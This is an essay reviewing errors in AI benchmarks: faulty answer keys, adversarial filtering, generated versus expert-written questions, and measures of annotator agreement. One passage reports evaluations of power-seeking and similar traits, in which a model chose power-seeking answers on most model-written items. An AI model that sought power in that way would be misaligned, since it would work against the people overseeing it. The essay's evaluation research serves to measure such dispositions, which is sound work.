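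The tests on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written questions about condensed matter theory, are more informative. Specialists reviewed every question, whether or not a model had failed it, and were asked to sketch their own approach before reading the author's solution. They found faults in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. After these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader and almost the same questions. The main weakness is that only one specialist reviewed each question, so there is no second opinion on whether a repair was needed or made the question easier.

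A small omission made one problem faulty in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems. The problem asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system but didn't say which of two common conventions it used for the strength of the spins. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert fixed the problem by adding one equation to specify the convention.

But repairs like this explain little of the change in CritPt scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on all 70 problems. When the Yale team graded the model on 56 of them with the original wording, it scored 82.6%. After the repairs, it scored 87.5% on the 54 problems they kept. The choice of problems can't explain most of the gap either, because the model would have scored 66% on all 70 even if it had failed the 14 omitted problems.

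Most of the gap therefore came from the grading, including the answer key. CritPt's official solutions are secret, so the Yale specialists solved the problems themselves and compared the model's answers with their own. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the official key is wrong, the official grader rejects correct answers, or the specialists sometimes made the same mistakes as the model. The specialists were allowed to use AI tools, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and that its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. That result supports the view that the low published scores were misleading, though Anthropic has an interest in a high score.

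### Why filtering collects wrong keys

HLE's builders used adversarial filtering, which removes the sound questions that the model can solve but keeps nearly all the questions with wrong answer keys.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answer keys. All 50 pass the filter, while the number of questions with correct keys that pass depends on the model.

| | Model solves 80% of sound questions | Model solves 95% of sound questions |
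|---|---|---|
| Sound questions that survive | 190 | about 48 |
| Questions with wrong keys that survive | 50 | 50 |
| Share of the final set with wrong keys | 21% | 51% |

The authors made mistakes in only 5% of their questions in both cases. In general, if a share *w* of the submissions have wrong keys and the model solves a share *s* of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

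w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

This share grows as models improve. Using a stronger model to make a benchmark harder also makes it less accurate, unless the question writers make fewer mistakes or somebody checks the answers more carefully.

The HLE figures fit this pattern. If 5% of the contributors' roughly 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those reached human reviewers, they would have made up about 27% of the 13,000 questions the reviewers received. This estimate is rough because the attempts include revised versions of the same question.

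The real effect is probably weaker than in the table. A model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question's author, or by guessing on a multiple-choice question. Human reviewers also catch some errors. If they found half the wrong keys in the example and rejected no sound questions, the final shares would fall to 12% and 34%. But hard questions are harder to check, so a quick review is least likely to find errors in the questions that pass a strong filter.

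In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of AI performance on medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 questions without knowing how other models had answered them. An objection counted only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answer key, also rejected the key. By this standard, at least 59 (55%) of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed were flawed, compared with at most six of 60 questions that all twelve had solved. Keeping only the questions that every model missed would therefore have produced a set that was more than half flawed.

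The auditor was a language model and may make some of the same mistakes as the models that failed. Most of the flaws it found were less serious than a wrong answer key. In the study's breakdown of 60 flawed questions on which the leading models disagreed, 39 were ambiguous or badly worded, 15 had another equally defensible answer, and only six had a wrong or outdated key.

After a benchmark comes out, faulty questions also make up more of the remaining failures as models learn to solve the sound ones. That is why 88% of GPT-5.6-Sol's persistent failures on HLE-Physics could be benchmark errors when at least 43% of the questions were faulty. Wrong keys also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score 85%, and a model that scores 95% has probably seen the key or makes the same mistakes as the question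 writers.

### Errors in questions from existing exams

MMLU is a useful comparison because nobody selected its questions for being hard for models. Students helped collect them from free online sources, including practice exams. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) presents MMLU-Redux, a sample that experts rechecked by hand, and estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Some of these errors arose in copying. For example, MMLU might give C as the answer where the source gives B, or omit a passage that a question refers to.

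That is well below the estimates for HLE, although the comparison is loose. The auditors used different definitions, and answers to undergraduate questions are easier to confirm than answers to questions at the edge of a field.

Official exams may start with even better answer keys. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which draws on Taiwanese exams, compared the official answers within 31,312 groups of repeated questions and found only two real contradictions. An exam board could repeat the same mistake, so this shows only that the keys are consistent. But it suggests that many errors in exam-based benchmarks arise when somebody copies the questions.

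EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes how Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested an inexpensive way to find the remaining errors in MMLU in December 2026. They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and looked for questions where all twelve chose the same answer and it differed from the key.

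The answer key was wrong in 63 of the 69 such cases, and the other six remain unresolved. In one question, the United States imports an entertainment system made in China, and the answer key has both net exports and GDP falling. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because GDP includes only what a country produces.

The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, the experts chose an answer that differed from both the key and the models' answer. So even when the key is wrong, a benchmark builder can't simply replace it with the answer that twelve models agree on.

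A shared answer from all the models that differed from the key was a reliable sign that the key was wrong, but this check missed most errors. Of the 85 keys in this set that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, the check flagged only 34. For the other 51, at least one model matched the wrong key or gave a different answer from the rest.

The models found 40% of the errors that the experts had found. If they found the same share of all errors, the 63 they found would imply about 158 wrong answer keys, or 2.9% of the questions. This rough estimate is probably too low, since both methods are likely to find the obvious mistakes and miss the subtle ones. It also covers only wrong keys, while the 6.49% from MMLU-Redux includes other faults such as missing context.

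### Finding wrong keys in harder benchmarks

Unanimity among models worked on MMLU because current models know most of the material. On harder questions, models often agree on a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight AI-generated answers were identical. By the official keys, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three standard tests, and 79% were wrong on MedXpertQA, a much harder test. Some of those keys may be wrong, but it is unlikely that most are.

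Models often make the same mistakes, so twelve models that reject an answer key are much weaker evidence against it than twelve independent experts would be. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of questions about images, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their errors had been unrelated.

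The same problem arises with GPQA, where other experts had to agree with the question writers' answers. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports checking three suspicious questions from GPQA Diamond by hand. Only one had independent evidence that its answer key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. Three questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why someone has to read a flagged question before changing it.

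Statistical methods can find errors even when models disagree. Truong and colleagues combine each question's discrimination with two measures of how strongly success on it is associated with success on the other questions. The calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

They first tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because an earlier human review had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid. The three statistics found these questions faster than simpler measures of how much models disagree, but none found all of them. The team then applied the method to nine benchmarks and had experts read the flagged questions, up to 84% of which had a clear flaw. A language model can save the experts time by reading the flagged questions first and giving a verdict on each, with a short reason, for the experts to check.

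Removing or correcting flawed questions changes model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. In the medical study, removing 125 flawed questions raised every model's score by two to three points and separated only one pair of tied models. On GSM8K, correcting the invalid questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Leading models solve nearly all of the sound GSM8K questions, so the faulty ones can determine their ranking.

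Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tested multiple-choice questions differently, by replacing the wrong options with city names. This should make the keyed answer easy to spot, so if a model still doesn't choose it, the question may be faulty. The method found between two and four of nine known flaws from MMLU-Redux. A wrong keyed answer to a chemistry question still looks more plausible than a city name if it is about chemistry, so the method is more likely to catch garbled questions than wrong facts.

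None of these methods works well on questions that every model fails, which adversarial filtering selects for. Even if the models agree on another answer, they may share a misconception. Somebody has to check the answer against outside evidence, as FutureHouse did.

Models can do part of that work. In *Unanimously Wrong*, models that were shown documents contradicting their unanimous answers gave up 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Just telling them to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers. But even with the documents, the models kept most of their wrong answers, so a benchmark builder would still need specialists to read the documents.

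## Whether generated questions are as valid and as hard as human-written ones

Expert-written benchmarks often contain faulty questions, so a generated benchmark could contain some too and still be as good. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would give people and a language model the same source texts and instructions, then check how many questions in each set are valid and how often other models answer them incorrectly.

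*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares generated questions with human-written ones. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of early 2024, to recreate parts of two reading tests from the original Wikipedia passages. DROP requires counting and calculation, and CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies. Both require careful reading but no specialist knowledge. Crowdworkers wrote the original questions, so the study doesn't show how GPT-4 Turbo compares with domain experts.

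CondaQA pairs each question with an original passage and three edited versions. One edit rewords the negation, another removes it, and a third changes what it applies to (its scope). In one passage, a man named Parsons loses nearly all his possessions in a fire, "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". The scope edit moves the guitar to the list of things destroyed, leaving the automobile as the only exception. The answer to "Was Parsons able to use his guitar after the fire?" is then yes for the original and no for the edited version, so a model that doesn't account for the exact wording will get one of them wrong.

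### Revising the prompts

Gill and colleagues started with the instructions given to the crowdworkers. After each revision, one of the researchers read 16 of the resulting questions and counted the valid ones.

| Prompt | Valid CondaQA questions | Valid DROP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' instructions | 19% to 25% | 63% |
| New prompt written for the model | 38% | 25% |
| Eight drafts per passage, with automatic filters | 69%, then 81% | 31%, then 44% |
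| Examples of types of reasoning added | 38% | 75% |
| Filter for questions that need outside knowledge | not used | 100% |
| **Best prompt, tested on about 115 questions** | **72.8%** | **88.7%** |

Including examples of types of reasoning in the prompt helped with DROP but halved the share of valid CondaQA questions, so a prompt that works for one benchmark may not work for another. Gill and colleagues also conclude that guidelines written for people make poor prompts. Their results support this for CondaQA questions, but for DROP the crowdworkers' instructions did much better than the first prompt written for the model.

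Both benchmarks did worse on the larger sample. With only 16 questions, each one counts for six percentage points, and a researcher who picks the best of several prompts will tend to pick one that did well partly by chance. Even if only 88.7% of a prompt's questions are valid, all 16 in a sample will be valid about 15% of the time.

GPT-4 Turbo made simple edits to passages more reliably than it wrote questions. It correctly removed a negation 98% of the time and reworded one 96% of the time. None of its first 16 edits to the scope of a negation were valid, but 89% were valid in the final test, after Gill and colleagues broke the task into steps. The model first wrote a question whose answer was the thing being negated, then changed the sentence so that the question had a different answer. It did worst at adding a reasoning step to a DROP question, where 65% of its attempts were valid.

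To count as valid, a CondaQA question only had to be about the negated statement and ask what followed from it. Validity didn't depend on a correct answer key, because crowdworkers supplied the answers. Three answered each question, and Gill and colleagues kept it if two of them agreed. The study therefore can't show how often GPT-4 Turbo would have written a wrong key, which was the main problem when Yuan and colleagues generated mathematics questions. The 1,242 human answers also cost $1,744, so the finished benchmarks cost much more than generation alone.

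### What 16 researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues then recruited 16 researchers and doctoral students who work on language processing. The participants saw pairs of questions, one generated and one from the original benchmark, in random order, and judged which better met the specification.

Gill and colleagues report that the researchers often preferred the generated versions, but the percentages come from very few pairs and don't show a clear preference. For CondaQA, the researchers preferred the generated question in 11 pairs and the human-written one in 10, and called the other 10 a tie. For DROP, they preferred the generated question in 8 pairs and the human-written one in 6, with 18 ties. They preferred the generated edits for rewording a negation, by 10 to 6, and the human-written edits for adding reasoning steps to DROP questions, by 11 to 6.

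That is still a good result for GPT-4 Turbo. Gill and colleagues suggest that the model's simpler edits followed the definitions more closely, while the crowdworkers interpreted the rules more freely and added flair. A reviewer who only checks questions against a specification won't credit flair, even if it makes a question harder.

The researchers were also strict, judging only 58% of the original CondaQA questions valid, compared with 65% of the generated ones. One of the study's authors had accepted 77% of the same generated questions. The 72.8% in the table is also based on one author's judgement, so it may be too high. But the human-written questions would probably fall well short of 100% under the same rules.

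### How much easier the generated questions were

Gill and colleagues tested five models on the human-written and generated versions of DROP and CondaQA, and most scored higher on the generated versions. On DROP, o3-mini scored 74.3 on the human-written questions and 90.9 on the generated ones, and the other four models gained between 18 and 24 points. On CondaQA, the gains ranged from almost zero for Llama 3.3 to 14 points for GPT-4o.

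The DROP result exaggerates the difference because the human-written sample was unusually hard. It contained only questions that other researchers had earlier chosen to extend with an extra reasoning step. Gill and colleagues noticed the low scores and published results for three models on larger samples, which I show here beside the original comparison.

| Model | Human-written, small sample | Human-written, larger sample | Generated |
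|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 83.1 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.5 | 70.9 | 74.6 |

The gap shrinks to between 2 and 7 points against the larger samples. This comparison is also imperfect because the passages differ, but it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's questions were only slightly easier than a typical DROP question.

The CondaQA sample doesn't have this problem, as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 scored about the same on it as on the full set. But it is small, and with 59 generated questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points. When Gill and colleagues asked about each passage in a separate chat, GPT-4o's gain fell from 14 points to 5, while Qwen2.5's rose from 6 to 17. The generated questions were probably easier, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

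The generated questions may have been easier partly because some didn't depend on the passage. One passage explains that the star Sigma Octantis is more than one degree from the south celestial pole and barely visible on a clear night. The crowdworker asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. To answer, a reader has to consider both the star's position and its faintness. GPT-4 Turbo asked whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas, which most people could answer without the passage. The human-written CondaQA questions were also longer, averaging 27 words to the generated questions' 18.

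The people and the model also worked under different conditions. The crowdworkers who wrote DROP had to write questions that an early reading model couldn't answer, a form of adversarial filtering. GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. Its prompts specified valid questions and broke the job into small steps. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the generated questions easier. They also dropped generated questions on which people disagreed, which probably removed some of the harder ones.

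Unclear wording can't explain most of the failures on the human-written questions, though it could have made those questions look harder than they were. In earlier tests, people answered 91.9% of the original CondaQA questions correctly, while o3-mini answered 72.4% correctly.

### When difficulty is only invalidity

A generated benchmark, like an expert-written one, can look hard because some of its answer keys are wrong. If 10% of the questions have wrong keys that no model matches, and models fail 10% of the rest, the overall failure rate is 19%. Questions with wrong keys also lower the benchmark's average discrimination.

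In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 16,669 generated questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. They gave each generator a summary of the topics in an existing benchmark, with quotas for format and difficulty. Ten models then answered the questions, and automatic checks and a model judge removed those that seemed ambiguous, marked with the wrong answer or otherwise broken.

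| Generator | Questions discarded | Average discrimination of the rest | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 84% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 86% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 81% |

Qwen's questions were slightly harder than GPT-5 mini's but much worse at separating strong models from weak ones. Across the six generators, those with higher discard rates tended to write questions that separated models less well (correlation about −0.62). Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that many apparently hard sets are hard because of ambiguity or errors. A generator that writes many obviously broken questions probably also writes subtly broken ones that get past the filter.

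That explanation is plausible, but six generators are too few to establish it. The correlation depends mostly on GPT-5 mini and falls to about −0.15 without that model. The generators' results also varied by subject. On computer science questions in Chinese, Qwen had the best discrimination of the six, and only 5% of its questions were discarded.

The study's counts are better evidence of a link between difficulty and invalidity. Each question was labeled by intended difficulty, from one-step recall at level 1 to many-step reasoning at level 5. The discard rates in this table are calculated from the numbers of questions written and kept at each level.

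| Intended difficulty | Questions written | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,272 | 4% |
| 2 | 4,072 | 6% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 11% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 16% |
| 5 | 1,554 | 20% |

The harder the questions were meant to be, the more of them the checks removed. The checks also removed 19% of the questions meant to exploit models' weaknesses, compared with 8% of ordinary ones. This may be because a generator has to solve its own problems and makes more mistakes on hard ones, but some of the increase may have other causes. The harder levels may have included more open-ended questions, which failed the checks more often than multiple-choice ones. The quality judge also saw some of the models' answers, so it may have mistaken disagreement about a hard question for a fault in it.

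Two people read a sample of 146 questions and between them found a fatal flaw in five, but they agreed on only one of those. This is too little evidence to tell whether the automatic checks were too strict or too lenient. Zheng and colleagues also had no human-written set for comparison, so their results rank the generators but don't show whether any could replace a human question writer.

### Generated questions that nobody checked

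Many generated benchmarks go into use without a human check, and the risk of flawed questions is greatest in languages that the builders don't speak. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined tests used to rank models in Icelandic. Three members of the team, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled samples of the questions as sound, flawed or severely flawed.

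Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions for MultiWikiQA-IS from Wikipedia articles, and nobody corrected them. Fewer than half of the 250 sampled questions were sound. In one case, an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal came with a question about which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The article mentions no Sigurjón, and the answer given was Salvör's parents. The questions for IcelandicQA were also generated from Wikipedia articles, by GPT-4o, but people then checked and corrected them. Ingimundarson and colleagues found IcelandicQA "much better", though it still contained errors.

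The human check probably explains much of this difference, but the two benchmarks also used different generators. In some cases the annotators knew that a benchmark was synthetic, which may have made them harsher. Their labels also combine language errors with factual errors, even though a model can often answer a clumsily worded question correctly.

A quick check can miss most of these problems. Crowdworkers had rated the fluency of 150 Icelandic questions from MultiWikiQA at an average of 2.68 out of 3. They were told to ignore whether a question could be answered, so a fluent question about a nonexistent son would have passed.

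Human involvement did not guarantee quality either. Belebele, a reading test, was supposed to be the work of fluent translators, but the Icelandic version of one question about countries uses the word for the bird instead of the country Turkey. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation. By contrast, the researchers found no severely flawed questions in a sample of 109 from WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted for Icelandic readers.

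Unchecked questions can also distort tests of a model's values, where difficulty doesn't matter. In 2022, Perez and colleagues released safety questions that include human-written and model-written sets for each of 16 traits. In a 2024 comparison, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The difference averaged 23 percentage points across all the traits.

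Part of the gap in power-seeking may come from inverted answer keys, which the same comparison found in that category. If the 88% comes from an inverted key, the true figure is 12%. Other model-written questions contained hints, including an option followed by "(DON'T PICK THIS)". When newer models were given a list of the topics that the human-written questions covered, they wrote replacement questions that reduced the average gap to 2 or 3 points. Much of the original difference therefore seems to have come from an old generator and a different choice of topics. An LLM judge rated the original model-written questions 8.1 out of 10 on average and the human-written ones 7.2, so the human-written questions weren't clearly better.

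### Trials with students

Generated questions have done better in some tests on people. For *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, Isley, Gilbert and colleagues gave ten-question exams to nearly 1,700 students in 91 American college classes in spring 2025. In 71 classes, mostly in science and mathematics, students answered questions that o3-mini had written from the course materials. The other 20 were all statistics classes, where students answered questions that experts had written for AP Statistics, a standardized exam in college-level statistics for American high-school students.

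o3-mini wrote one question at a time, and a second prompt to the same model judged it good or bad. Both verdicts went into the next prompt as examples, until there were 20 good questions. o3-mini then checked the answers, removed questions whose answer it disagreed with, and chose the ten that it considered hardest.

Students answered about 60% of the generated questions correctly and 39% of the expert ones. Isley and colleagues used a shared test at the start of the semester to adjust for differences in ability between the classes, with a two-parameter model from item response theory. They estimated that an average student would have about a 64% chance of correctly answering a typical generated question and a 40% chance of correctly answering a typical expert one. Average discrimination was 1.3 for the generated questions and 1.2 for the expert ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

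Isley and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of question performed comparably, which is fair for discrimination, but the generated questions were clearly easier. The comparison also favours o3-mini in some ways, because it wrote questions for each course, while the experts had written theirs for a national exam in 2012. The classes weren't assigned at random, and the two groups studied different subjects, so some of the difference may come from the subjects.

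A trial in Polish schools was less encouraging. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues mixed questions written by GPT-4o with real ones from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, and gave them to 1,201 fourth-grade pupils in late 2024. They corrected spelling in the generated questions and removed duplicates and plainly incorrect questions, but made no other changes.

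| | TIMSS mathematics | Generated mathematics | TIMSS science | Generated science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions analysed** | 47 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| **Too easy** | 1 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| **Too difficult** | 1 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| **Low or negative discrimination** | 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

GPT-4o's main problem was judging what ten-year-olds can do. Its multiple-choice mathematics questions were often too easy and its open-ended science questions too hard. But the generated questions measured nearly the same abilities as the human-written ones. Pupils' estimated abilities on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science.

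The results of the two trials are compatible because the trials were run under different conditions. o3-mini is a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o, and it wrote only multiple-choice questions in English and discarded many of its drafts. GPT-4o wrote in Polish, partly in open-ended formats, with almost no selection. Its questions were also held to a higher standard, because experts had developed and piloted the TIMSS questions for this age group. Muszyński and colleagues describe their test as a worst case, yet many of GPT-4o's questions had no serious statistical problem.

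### Hard for students, easy for models

Neither trial shows that generated questions would make a good benchmark for language models. Isley and colleagues kept a question only if o3-mini agreed with the answer when checking its own work. The model would therefore have scored close to 100% on these exams, while the students scored 60%. This selection is the opposite of adversarial filtering. It makes sense for a college exam, where a wrong answer key is worse than an easy question, but it removes the questions that would be most useful for testing o3-mini or anything stronger.

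Students and models also fail for different reasons. A student may have skipped a lecture, forgotten a definition or run out of time. A model has usually been trained on many textbooks on the subject, so a question that tests recall of the course can separate strong students from weak ones but hardly distinguishes between models. Models have also failed at tasks most people can do, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture or working out whether Parsons still had a guitar.

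A question's discrimination, or how well it separates stronger test takers from weaker ones, depends on who takes it. A question that separates college students well can't separate models that all answer it correctly. A benchmark builder therefore has to test the questions on models about as strong as those the benchmark is meant for. Testing them on students can still help find confusing questions.

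### Whether models can judge difficulty

If a model could predict how hard a question is, benchmark builders could generate many drafts and keep the hard ones without testing them all. Results so far are mixed, partly because the model has to estimate difficulty for test-takers other than itself.

o3-mini did fairly well with college students. Its instructions asked for exams on which an average student would score around 50%, and the students scored 60%. However, it had already picked the hardest half of its questions, and it had seen five AP Statistics questions as a guide to the right level. Its questions still turned out easier than the AP ones.

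GPT-4o did worse. When Muszyński and colleagues prompted it for more challenging questions, these weren't consistently harder for the pupils than questions from the simpler prompt. One of GPT-4o's questions was to find the largest number that can be added to 84, which is divisible by 4, so that the result is still divisible by 4. No such number exists, since one can always add a larger multiple of 4. The model didn't recognize that the question was impossible, so it couldn't judge its difficulty. When the researchers asked it to solve the question and estimate the right school level, it answered 4 and recommended the question for fifth or sixth grade.

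In the Polish study, only one of the 16 science questions that teachers selected was too difficult, compared with 12 of the 32 that came straight from the two prompts. The teachers may have judged difficulty better, or they may only have chosen a safer format. Of their 16 questions, 14 were multiple-choice, while most of the questions that proved too difficult were open-ended. In mathematics, the teachers' questions were no better matched to the pupils than the others.

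When a benchmark is for models, its builder can have a model try the questions, as BenchMaker does. Gill and colleagues describe a more careful procedure in which people check each batch of questions, several other people answer it, and models then take the test. This repeats until the questions are hard enough. They consider the procedure too laborious to be practical, and it would bring back adversarial filtering, which they had tried to avoid.

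### What newer generators might change

Most of the generators in these studies are old. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and o3-mini and most of the BenchBench models date from 2025. None of these studies compares questions from a 2026 model with questions domain experts wrote from the same instructions, with other models answering both sets. Gill and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with crowdworkers, and the two studies that used expert-written exam questions gave them to students.

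Newer models will probably make fewer of the simpler mistakes, such as ignoring the specification, writing awkward Icelandic or offering two correct options. Only 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's questions were discarded, although the checks were too different from those of Gill and colleagues to compare the rates directly. Difficulty is harder to predict, because the models that take the test are improving too. A stronger generator can write harder questions with correct answers, but a model of similar strength may score just as well on them as GPT-4o did on GPT-4 Turbo's.

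A direct comparison of generated and expert-written questions would need to check the answer keys before comparing scores. Otherwise, the set with more errors in its answer key might seem harder.

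## How far expert annotators agree

Benchmark builders usually settle doubts about a question by asking experts, but experts often disagree. In the Yale-led audit of physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers disagreed about more than a quarter of the questions that two of them checked. Published agreement figures vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what the experts judged and how researchers measured agreement.

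### Valid questions, correct answers and good responses

Experts can disagree about whether a question is valid, what its answer is, or how good a response to it is. Two chemists may find a question clear but give different answers. Two lawyers may reach the same conclusion about a contract but disagree about whether a memo explaining that conclusion deserves a high mark.

Patel and colleagues measured agreement on validity and quality in their business benchmark. On the ten questions that all three annotators judged, they considered every question and reference solution usable. The rubrics they wrote themselves averaged 10.7 criteria, but any two for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria, even though the annotators had the same solution in front of them.

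The annotators agreed on the validity of all ten questions, but such a small sample is limited evidence of how often they would agree in general. If they normally disagreed about one question in four, they would still have a 6% chance of agreeing on all ten.

The annotators' agreement with the automated grader also depended on how the researchers measured it. Annotators called 96% of its scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, but only 40% of its scores were within 10 percentage points of the score the annotator had given earlier, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54. People will accept many scores that they wouldn't have given themselves, so asking only whether a score is acceptable will show much higher agreement than comparing the scores directly.

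### Measuring agreement among several annotators

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more. It finds the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label for each item, then averages this over the items. Chance agreement is the share of pairs that would match if annotators picked labels at random, in the same proportions as they used them overall.

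In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428 on 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. For each pair, three people from a pool of 16 chose the better report, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The reports appeared in random order, so each position should have won about half the time. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.428.

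Both kinds of kappa fall when one label dominates. The two people who checked BenchBench's generated questions rarely reported a fatal flaw, so they agreed on 97% of the questions, but kappa is only about 0.3. If everybody gives the same label every time, as Patel's annotators did on validity, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items, if one label is much more common than the others. Some researchers therefore use AC1, the coefficient that Zec and colleagues prefer. In one study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two annotators gave identical labels to 106 of 112 items (94.6%), and AC1 was 0.94. Kappa for the same items could be similar or much lower, depending on the mix of labels.

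Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels on every item and treats all disagreements as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha has neither limitation:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. In this invented example, three graders mark four answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and two marks are missing.

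| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5 | 4 | – |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer 4 | 1 | – | 1 |

Alpha is 0.31 if any difference between scores counts as a full disagreement. It is 0.89 if disagreements are weighted by the square of the difference, so that 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as 4 against 5. The graders clearly agree about which answers are good, but the first version of alpha doesn't reflect this. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa also count small differences less than large ones.

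Patwardhan and colleagues used a simpler measure of agreement for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Graders marked each model's work as worse than a professional's, equal to it or better. Two graders got full credit for the same verdict and half credit if only one called it a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues say kappa and alpha apply less directly to ordered verdicts like these. The objection is fair for the basic forms of kappa, but alpha can handle ordered labels.

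### Narrow criteria and overall preferences

Experts agree most when they only have to check whether something specific is present. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), annotators with PhD-level training read 12 research reports and decided whether each satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy a long list of criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.841 on 3,695 judgements. One criterion, for a report on the history of dungeon games, was about how the developers of *Rogue* stopped players from copying their saved games to avoid permanent death. To judge this, an annotator only has to find the passage and compare it with the criterion.

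High agreement of this kind doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. A language model wrote them from links between Wikipedia pages, and two annotators can easily agree that a report omits a fact even if few readers would want it.

The best LLM judge agreed less with the human labels when "partially satisfied" was a separate label (macro-F1 of 0.806) than when it counted as a failure (0.893). Macro-F1 scores each label separately and averages the results, so a judge can't score well just by choosing the most common one. Because of this gap, Huang and colleagues score partial coverage as zero, which makes grading more consistent but treats a report that covers half of a point like one that never mentions it.

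Choosing the better of two whole reports is harder because the annotator has to weigh strengths against weaknesses, such as when one report answers the question more directly but the other is more complete. In the study by Lv and colleagues, agreement also varied by subject, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement was 50% in each field, two annotators agreed on about 75% of the law pairs and 67% of the arts pairs. Even the kappa for law is far below the 0.841 for narrow criteria, so the kind of judgement seems to matter more than the subject.

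Two features of the study probably lowered agreement:

- The researchers kept only the two best reports on each topic, so annotators rarely saw an obviously bad one, and they couldn't call a tie.
- The annotators had at least a master's degree but moved between subjects. They could decline a pair outside their expertise, but the people comparing two legal reports were not necessarily lawyers.

GDPval's graders worked in the occupation concerned, and their agreement of 70.8% was close to the 71.4% among Lv's annotators. But GDPval gives half credit when only one of two graders chooses a tie, which makes its figure slightly easier to reach. Two graders choosing at random among the three verdicts would score 56%, compared with 50% if they never chose a tie.

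OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The experts' own agreement was only 15 to 21 points above chance, so the gap is between a quarter and a third of that margin. Agreement was highest on the work of weaker models, which graders could easily tell from a professional's, so the same graders would probably agree less as models improve.

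| What the annotators judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a business question was usable | Raw agreement | 100% (ten questions) |
| Whether a report met a narrow criterion | Cohen's kappa | 0.841 |
| Which of two reports was better | Fleiss' kappa | 0.428 |
| Which of two reports was better | Raw agreement | 71.4% |
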